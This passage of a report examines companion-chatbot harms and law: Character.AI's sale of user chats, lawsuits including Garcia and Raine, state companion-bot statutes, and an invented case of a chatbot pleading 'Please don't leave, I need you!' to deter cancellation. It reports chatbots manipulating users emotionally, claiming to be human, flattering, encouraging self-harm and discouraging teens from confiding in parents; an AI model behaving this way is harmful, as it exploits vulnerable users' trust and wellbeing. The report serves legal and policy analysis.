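The winning bid excludes the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main demands, but it may not protect everyone who used the app as a child. The states fear that the company has classified many children's data as adult data, and the sale could include the data of a child who gave a false age. It could also include a 19-year-old's chats from when she was 16, because the exclusion appears to depend on a user's current age. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the excluded data.

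Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, so they would avoid the sudden loss that Soulmate's users suffered. The announcement offers no export tool, no deadline for deleting data before the transfer, and no support for young users whose accounts stay behind. Earlier in 2026, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company introduced measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to mental health resources. These measures are useful, but they don't help users decide whether to leave their chats with a new owner.

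### What the chats are worth and what users agreed to

The company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer", since Smirks and Pangs plans to keep running the app. Even so, the chats are valuable to whoever runs it. They help retain customers, many of whom would leave if their character forgot everything overnight. Character.AI's chat histories could also be used for training, as Chai used its users' conversations to train its reward model. An advertiser could use the chats to learn what someone fears or desires. An owner could use the risk scores to protect users in crisis or to exploit them.

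The $24.7 million price gives only a rough idea of this value because it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. It works out to about $1.30 for each of the roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors. The possible harm to a user is unrelated to that figure. A user can't take back a confession about an affair or a suicide attempt the way they can change a stolen password.

The attorneys general and the company disagree about whether users consented. The attorneys general point to a privacy policy in which the company told users it did not sell personal information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company argues that the same policy permits this transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The policy's wording matters because US bankruptcy law restricts sales that a company's privacy policy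 forbids. The court can approve such a sale only after an ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held, and only if no one shows that the sale would break other laws.

Users may also have relied on what the characters told them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A distressed 15-year-old might be less likely than an adult to recognise this as part of the fiction.

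Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. The seller's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what it would do afterwards. The terms have since changed, as the exclusion of minors shows. The company now describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but that statement in an announcement is much weaker than a duty in the court's order would be.

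Attachment makes users' consent to a change of owner less free. A user who distrusts the new owner can delete her account, but then she loses the companion. An assessor should ask whether users could refuse the transfer and still take their chats and the chatbot's character elsewhere. If they couldn't, most of them staying is weak evidence that they agreed.

### How to change or withdraw a companion responsibly

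1. Assess the change before making it. Do and colleagues suggest asking whether it removes something that sustains the relationship, whether it directly affects children or people with mental health problems, whether users will know what is changing and when, and whether they will get practical help.
2. Give notice, with a date and a plain account of what will go and what will stay. In one experiment, people felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI, and the warning helped the most attached people most. Soulmate's week was short for anyone with years of chats to save, and a month seems a more reasonable minimum. The company should give the notice in its own name, because a character that announces its own death could distress people needlessly.
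3. Let users export their chats, the character's description and its stored memories in a format that other software can read. Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, provided an export tool when it turned to business customers.
4. Let users delete their data before it changes hands, including any risk scores, and confirm that the deletion has happened. The export tool has to come first, or people may leave their secrets with a stranger to avoid losing their only record of the companion.
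5. Keep the old version available to existing users for a fixed period. When the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, ran out of money, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working.
6. Refund unused subscriptions, offer a chance to say goodbye, and provide access to human help, especially in the first two weeks. The farewell should be kind as well as honest, since a cold one left some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial feeling worse.

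A bankrupt company may have no staff or money left to build export and deletion tools, so these tools are most useful if they exist when the product launches.

### Removing a harmful feature from people attached to it

Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected. In October 2025, for example, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, after a 14-year-old user's suicide had led to legal and regulatory pressure. It first limited these users to two hours a day. Losing access greatly distressed some of them, although the company had made the change to protect them.

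The distress users feel when a chatbot is changed, closed or sold is a harm, and it falls mostly on the people who relied on the chatbot most. The company encouraged the bond and can foresee the effect of breaking it. But users' grief can't give them a veto over these changes, because a company could then protect any harmful feature by making people attached to it.

How quickly a company should act depends on the rate of harm. Suppose a feature seriously harms 10 users a week. Removing it overnight would seriously distress 200 users, and four weeks' notice would halve that number. Waiting four weeks harms 40 people and spares 100 from distress, so giving notice is better if the two harms are about equally bad. If the feature harms 100 users a week, waiting harms 400 and still spares only 100, so the company should remove it at once. When the harm is a risk of death, even a much lower rate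 justifies immediate removal, with human help available the same day.

Delay also makes removal more painful, because more people form bonds in the meantime. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, before many people could have grown attached to that version, whereas some Replika users had been intimate with their companions for years. A company that suspects a feature is harmful can stop offering it to new users immediately, even if it needs longer to decide about existing ones. It can also keep the companion's name, memories and manner of speaking where these aren't part of the problem. And it can tell users that the company made the change, so that they don't take the chatbot's refusal as rejection by someone they love.

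## How to show consumer harm under general law

A chatbot can leave someone worse off without anyone having broken the law. In the United States, most legal complaints about chatbots allege a deceptive practice, an unfair practice, or a product defect. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A product-defect claim alleges that the product was unreasonably dangerous and injured someone.

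The definitions of deceptive and unfair practices come from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the Commission (FTC) can enforce. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, which often let consumers sue too. Injured people or their families bring defect claims under state injury law.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the complainant must show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
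| Deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice | Advertisements, app-store descriptions, what characters say about themselves, surveys of what users believed |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Billing and cancellation records, the company's own experiments, complaints, the cost of a safer version |
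| Design defect | The product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the danger; the defect caused the injury | Internal tests, rival products without the feature, chat logs, medical records |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Internal warnings, the notices users saw, what the user or a parent would have done |

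(States differ in which test they use for a design defect.)

The FTC can prove deception without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Whether a claim is deceptive depends on how a reasonable member of its audience would understand it, so an advertisement aimed at children must not mislead an ordinary child. A chatbot that says "I love you" probably doesn't deceive most adults about what it is, because most users know they are talking to software. The FTC would have a stronger case against misleading claims about privacy, professional qualifications or health benefits, since a sensible adult could easily believe them.

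An unfairness claim requires substantial injury, which under the FTC's 1980 policy statement usually means loss of money or damage to health or safety. Emotional harm alone isn't ordinarily enough, but a small loss can qualify if it falls on many people. Unwanted subscription payments are therefore a strong basis for an unfairness claim, and separation distress is a weak one.

Defect claims usually require a physical injury, but under strict liability the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the lawyer Rinkerman (2026) adds that courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of a danger and gave no warning, or that skipped adequate safety studies despite knowing of a raised risk. Companies therefore have a financial reason to study dependence properly, but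 if a study finds harm and they do nothing, it will be evidence against them.

### A guilt-laden farewell, tested for unfairness

In this invented case, Elena pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot called Theo. Whenever she says goodnight, it answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!" It says the same when she says she is going to cancel, and she puts off cancelling.

The unfairness test concerns a practice's effect on customers in general, so Elena's story isn't enough. Suppose the company's records show that 20,000 subscribers a month tell their character they mean to cancel. In an experiment, the company randomly showed these subscribers either the plea or a plain goodbye. Of those who saw the plain goodbye, 80% cancelled that month, compared with 70% of those who saw the plea.

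1. **Is there substantial injury?** If everyone saw the plea, it would delay 2,000 cancellations a month. Suppose these people stay for three more months on average and pay $30 each, and 40% of them later say they are glad they stayed. The other 1,200 pay $36,000 for something they didn't want, or $432,000 over a year of such months. That is a small sum per person but a real financial loss. The goodnight plea is harder to count as an injury. In the farewell experiment described earlier, a similar plea held people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, which comes to 2.6 hours a year if it happens every night.
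2. **Could consumers reasonably avoid it?** The company will argue that Elena could have closed the app, and that 70% of people cancelled despite the plea. Elena can answer that she had no warning of it when she subscribed, and that it makes leaving feel like abandoning someone. This is the most contestable part of the test. The company's case improves if users can switch the pleading off. Elena's improves if the people who stayed were mostly those who had already shown signs of dependence.
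3. **Do the benefits outweigh the injury?** The company will describe how much comfort Theo gives. But the relevant comparison is with the same Theo saying a plain goodbye, which would comfort people nearly as well and cost almost nothing to introduce. Some users do enjoy a character who misses them, and the company could offer them that as an option.

On these figures, a regulator would have a good case against the plea at cancellation but a poor one against the plea at bedtime, unless records showed that the bedtime plea made people lose sleep. If Elena has to get past Theo's plea to reach the cancel button, the regulator may find it easier to use a separate federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies to give customers a simple way to stop recurring charges for online subscriptions.

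### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest court ruling on a companion chatbot came from a suit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas whose experiments appear earlier), and Google. According to her complaint, Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used the app.

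The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts all this as fact, including the addiction, because the defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the complaint is true and decide only whether the defendants could then be liable. The order is therefore not a finding that Character.AI addicted a child.

Conway ruled on 20 May 2025 and let nearly everything proceed.

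| Claim or objection | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Survived in part | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Survived | Characters insisted that they were real people |
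| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The company received fees and personal data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Google's liability | Survived | Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and knew of the dangers |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia |
| Founders' objection that a Florida court had no power over them | Denied for the time being | Garcia could first gather evidence on the point |

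#### Design and expression

Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. In one case the order discusses, a mother couldn't bring a defect claim over a video game that she said had inspired her son's killer. In another, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff's claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it. He said the app had distracted a driver who then hit him.

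Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. She treated the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as expression, and the following as design: the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so she allowed the defect claims to go ahead as far as they concerned the design.

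Design and content are hard to separate, because the mannerisms, which included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", are also words on a screen. A manipulative farewell raises the same difficulty. On Conway's reasoning, a complaint about a reward model that selects whatever keeps people talking is more likely to survive than one that quotes Theo's plea, because it concerns the design rather than a particular sentence. Other courts may not follow that reasoning. A California state court held that social media platforms are not products for the purposes of defect claims, although it allowed young users to sue the companies for negligence.

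#### What Sewell believed

The deception claim survived partly because Garcia made specific allegations. When a consumer claim amounts to fraud, federal courts require the complaint to identify the misleading statement, when and where it appeared, who was responsible, how it misled the person and what the company gained. Garcia cited characters that denied being chatbots and alleged that Sewell believed them. She also cited characters labelled as therapists, but the court noted that she did not specifically allege that Sewell thought they were licensed.

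A private complaint under Florida's act has to connect the false statement to the user's own belief and loss. That will be difficult for the many attached users who know their companion is software. The act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so it is more useful to someone seeking a refund of subscription fees than to a bereaved family.

#### The undecided speech question

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. In a motion quoted by AEI, a think tank, the company said courts have consistently dismissed suits over allegedly harmful speech, including speech said to have caused a minor's suicide. AEI agrees that a great deal of precedent supports this.

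Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

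The order doesn't hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, though people on both sides have treated it as important. Garcia's lawyers called it "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises the constitutional analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give false hope about the final result. A higher court might have settled the matter, but Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early.

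#### Settlement and dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties announced that they had agreed in principle to settle. The plaintiffs dismissed the case on 15 October 2026 "with prejudice", so they can't bring it again. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website, the settlement terms are not on the docket, and three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. One plaintiff described her agreement as part of a global settlement with many claimants.

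A settlement doesn't establish whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death. Either side may settle a case it would likely win, the company to avoid a trial and the family to avoid years of litigation. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide and that OpenAI rushed the product to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder.

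In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the weeks before he died. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

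In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted only selected portions of the chats. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Until a court has examined the full record, the family's excerpts and OpenAI's count of referrals each reflect one side's selection of the evidence.

Many similar suits have followed. In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases, including Raine (California Superior Court, 2026). According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to psychological decline. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply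 as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation. Each plaintiff still has to prove the facts of their own case.

Two of the suits concern the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes one suit for Adams's estate and another for Soelberg's, which alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that his mother was spying on him. A federal judge allowed the Soelberg suit to continue in April 2026 because the case in state court wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).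 That reason has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

Most of these suits concern a general-purpose assistant, and several are more about delusions or dangerous advice than attachment, so an assessor can't cite them all as cases of emotional dependence.

### The states' consumer-protection suits

Attorneys general have an advantage over families because they can challenge a company's marketing and design without proving what caused a particular death. They can also ask for a penalty for each violation.

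Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. The state accuses the company of preying on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, and asks the court to bar further deceptive or unfair practices, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). The state also seeks at least $2,000 per violation, LegalReader reports. The company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s.

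In October 2026 the state disclosed passages it had previously kept hidden. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes 2025 conversations in which characters allegedly insulted users and encouraged them to hurt themselves. The complaint says some of the users were children but doesn't give the users' ages, and a few excerpts can't show how often this happened. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report abusive replies, and this email could be more useful than the excerpts. If it is genuine, it is evidence that the company had been told of the problem, and what staff did next would bear on whether the company acted responsibly. Character Technologies' later bankruptcy doesn't normally prevent a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but it may make a penalty hard to collect.

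On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraud, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The total could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $50 million if it counted each of 5,000 misled parents as a violation, but $10,000 if it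 counted one advertising campaign as a single violation.

A federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling settles only which court will hear the case. Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

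On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. They say this won users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Arizona's suit comes closest to emotional dependence, because it alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told the chatbot. Other parts of the suits concern hacking by AI agents rather than attachment.

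OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers and its reminders to take breaks. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company also says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks. OpenAI can fairly cite these figures against the suggestion that most teenagers depend on ChatGPT, but they don't rebut a claim about the heaviest users, whose use an average can hide. As of 25 October, according to Moen, no court had ruled on the merits of the suits by Florida and the other states against OpenAI.

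### The FTC, Italy and European law

In January 2025, advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Replika's maker, Luka, advertised health benefits without adequate evidence and designed its companions to make people emotionally dependent. They also objected that Replika prompted users during intimate conversations to pay for an upgrade. The allegation about health benefits is the easiest to test, because the FTC can ask an advertiser for the studies behind its claims. To prove the allegation about dependence, the FTC would need controlled evidence of the kind described in earlier sections. The FTC has no duty to act on complaints, which anyone can file.

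In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and teenagers, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. Luka did not receive an order. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law, so an order is not evidence of wrongdoing. The answers could still be valuable, because the companies have experimental results and retention data that outsiders lack.

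In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age check, although Luka said it excluded minors. The authority could establish all of this from documents and the app itself. It did not have to decide whether Replika makes people dependent, so the fine is not evidence that it does.

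European Union law also has a general ban on unfair commercial practices, which national authorities enforce. The ban, set out in a 2005 directive, covers misleading practices, aggressive practices and any other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic decisions. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. A court can consider whether the company exploited a misfortune that it knew was impairing someone's judgement, or put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract.

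Theo's plea would be easier to challenge under the directive than in the United States, because the directive doesn't require proof of substantial injury. The authority has to show that the plea is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about the service that they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission interprets such decisions broadly in its guidance and includes a decision to keep using an online service, so the bedtime plea might meet this test. If a practice is likely to affect only a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the company could reasonably foresee this, the authority judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Loneliness isn't one of the listed causes of vulnerability, and a company could argue that lonely adults are no more credulous than anyone else.

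### What chat logs can prove

Someone who sues over an injury has to show that it would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing. Many courts also accept proof that the wrongdoing was a substantial factor among several.

Chat logs are good evidence of what the chatbot and the user said, and when. They can show that the chatbot discouraged someone from talking to a parent, or that it kept up a romance with a user who had given his age as 14. They may also show what the company had a chance to notice. They can't show what the user was thinking, what else was happening in the user's life at the time, or what the user would have done without the chatbot.

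The same chat log can support opposite readings. In his last messages, Sewell told his favourite character that he could "come home" to her, and she encouraged him. His mother reads this as encouragement to die. A defendant could reply that the system was continuing a love story and that the messages never mentioned death. That reply might help the company against a claim that it intended harm, but it could weaken its defence against a design defect claim, because a product that can't distinguish a love story from a child's suicidal messages is arguably defective.

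To judge OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help in Adam Raine's chats, a court would also have to know how many of his messages called for a referral, what else the replies contained, and whether the referrals continued through his last chats.

Statistics about groups rarely settle an individual case. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the possible warning sign of dependence appeared in roughly 25.4% of people with a warm chatbot and 21% of people with a cold one. If the sign were an injury, 21 of the 25.4 cases per 100 people with a warm chatbot would have occurred with a cold one too, so warmth would account for 4.4 of them, or about 17%. A person chosen at random from those cases could not show that warmth probably caused the injury. Without other evidence about that person, warmth would have to at least double the risk.

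A regulator needs to show only the effect on the whole group. Among a million users, the same difference would mean 44,000 more people affected. The regulator could prove a large harm without identifying anyone who suffered it, which is a good reason to bring claims about small average effects to a regulator rather than an injury court.

To strengthen an individual case, an assessor can compare the chat logs with school, medical and sleep records, and look closely at any period without the chatbot, though even that may be inconclusive. Sewell's parents took away his phone five days before he died. Separation from the character may have severely distressed him, or an existing illness may have worsened.

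### Prior illness, misuse and free speech

Defendants often argue that the user was already ill. This has some scientific support, since distress often comes before heavy chatbot use. But injury law doesn't excuse a company because its victim was unusually fragile. If a chatbot made an existing depression worse, the company can be liable for the added harm. Families who sue therefore have to show how the illness was developing before the user began using the chatbot.

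Claims over a suicide face a further difficulty, because Florida courts generally impose no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has custody of that person, as a hospital may. Conway agreed that Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell, but she allowed the negligence claim on the principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it.

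Misuse is a stronger defence when the company could not have predicted it. Any chatbot company should expect that some teenagers will lie about their age or present a real crisis as fiction. The company is harder to blame when a user repeatedly defeats safeguards with elaborate tricks, although it may have known that the safeguards were easy to defeat.

The free-speech defence could end many suits if courts accept it. Its supporters argue that people have a right to read disturbing fiction and that a court order to change a company's chatbot characters' conversations is censorship. Courts have protected books, films and games on these grounds even when a family blamed them for a death. Critics answer that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can send a particular child requests to stay faithful to it, and that no human author chose its words. Both arguments have merit, and no appellate court ruled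 on them in Garcia. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that, in another case, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. The law is hard to apply to chatbots because the company's own model generates the replies.

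A company that misleads people in its own advertising gets little protection from the First Amendment, which doesn't cover misleading commercial claims, or from Section 230, which covers only other people's content. If a company promises that chats are private and then sells them, or advertises its chatbot as a therapist when it isn't one, a complainant can rely on the company's own words and doesn't have to prove that the chatbot made anyone dependent.

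## How to apply the rules written for companion chatbots

Under general consumer law, a complainant has to show that a company misled or injured people. Laws written for companion chatbots instead set specific duties, such as telling users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. A regulator can act on a breach without proving that it hurt anyone. Working out which duties apply is difficult, because an assessor needs to know whether the law covers the chatbot, whether the duty is in force yet, and often whether the company knew that the user was under 18.

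Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force as of December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since passed second, much stricter laws, which also take effect in 2027.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

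Suppose a man talks to a general-purpose assistant every night about his divorce. Whether a companion law protects him depends on where he lives.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance are exempt, but an assistant that discusses a user's divorce every night is being used for more than that. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

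New York's current law, Article 47, is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers a chatbot only if its design simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of Replika could not rely on that exclusion, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant plausibly could, however its customers use it.

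New York's second law closes that gap for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A customer-service bot or research tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so the law would cover ChatGPT.

Connecticut's law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, which probably includes the main general-purpose assistants. Tobey and colleagues group it with the laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which extend to any bot that simulates human conversation, but Connecticut's enacted text is narrower. An assessor should check summaries of these laws against the final wording.

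Exemptions deserve particular attention because companies lobby over them. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get states to word their safety rules to exempt some key products.

### Duties already in force in the United States

| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
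| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | For all users, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Known minors, at least every three hours | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer the user to a crisis service |
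| Sexual content | For known minors, reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | None |
| Reporting | Annual, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

(The New York entries come from New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) on crisis protocols, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) on notices and New York State Senate's *Section 1703* on enforcement.)

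California's law lets a user sue for at least $1,000 without putting a figure on the harm, but she still has to show that the violation injured her. If a company failed to remind a 15-year-old to take a break and she stayed up all night, the company will argue that she would have ignored the reminder. New York's attorney general can penalise a company for a missing notice without having to rebut that argument.

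Hawaii's law also requires disclosure and a crisis protocol. According to Tobey and colleagues, it is the only one of the twelve laws without an exemption for business chatbots.

Since 1 October 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, has required companies to give consumers written notice of the key terms before selling or renewing any AI subscription. The notice must cover whether the company can limit or remove access to features or reduce their quality. Had the rule applied in 2023, Replika would have had to tell subscribers that it could remove features such as erotic role-play, but it could still have removed them. Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce the requirement.

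### What changes in 2027

#### Connecticut

SB 5's companion rules start on 1 January 2027. For all users, a company must have a protocol for signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the company must either display a constant label or give notice at the start of the day's first conversation and then every three hours (every hour for minors). A chatbot that is plainly software may need no notice.

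SB 5 comes close to banning manipulative farewells to users whom the company knows or has reason to believe are minors. The company must take measures that at least meet industry standards to stop the chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to leave, use it less or delete the account. The same provision requires measures against excessive praise, simulated romance and requests for money to keep the relationship going.

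The ban applies to techniques "intended to extend interaction", so intent matters here too. It also doesn't mention the curiosity hook ("one more thing"), which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The attorney general could argue that the hook is a statement designed to discourage a break, but the case would be much easier to make against "Please don't leave, I need you!"

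#### New York

New York's second law, Article 48, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter them, or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a court could order a company to shut its chatbot down and destroy data. The attorney general can also seek up to $25,000 per violation.

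Some of these bans fit the evidence better than others. Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot made adults more attached, which supports limits on chatbots claiming to have feelings, at least if teenagers react similarly. The chatbot's memory barely affected attachment in the same trial, yet Article 48 bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about health or personal matters in any previous session or more than 12 hours ago.

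That ban could also make the chatbot less safe. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and says on Tuesday that she has "decided", a chatbot that can't use Monday's conversation may miss what she means. California's new law limits memory but exempts information needed for a child's safety. Article 48 has no such exception, although the attorney general can make rules about how it works.

#### California

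On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults for minors from 1 July 2027, and only a parent with a linked account can change them:

- one hour per continuous session
- two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no memory of past conversations, though for users aged 16 or 17 the company may leave it on if it has effective safeguards

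The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and act on any it finds.

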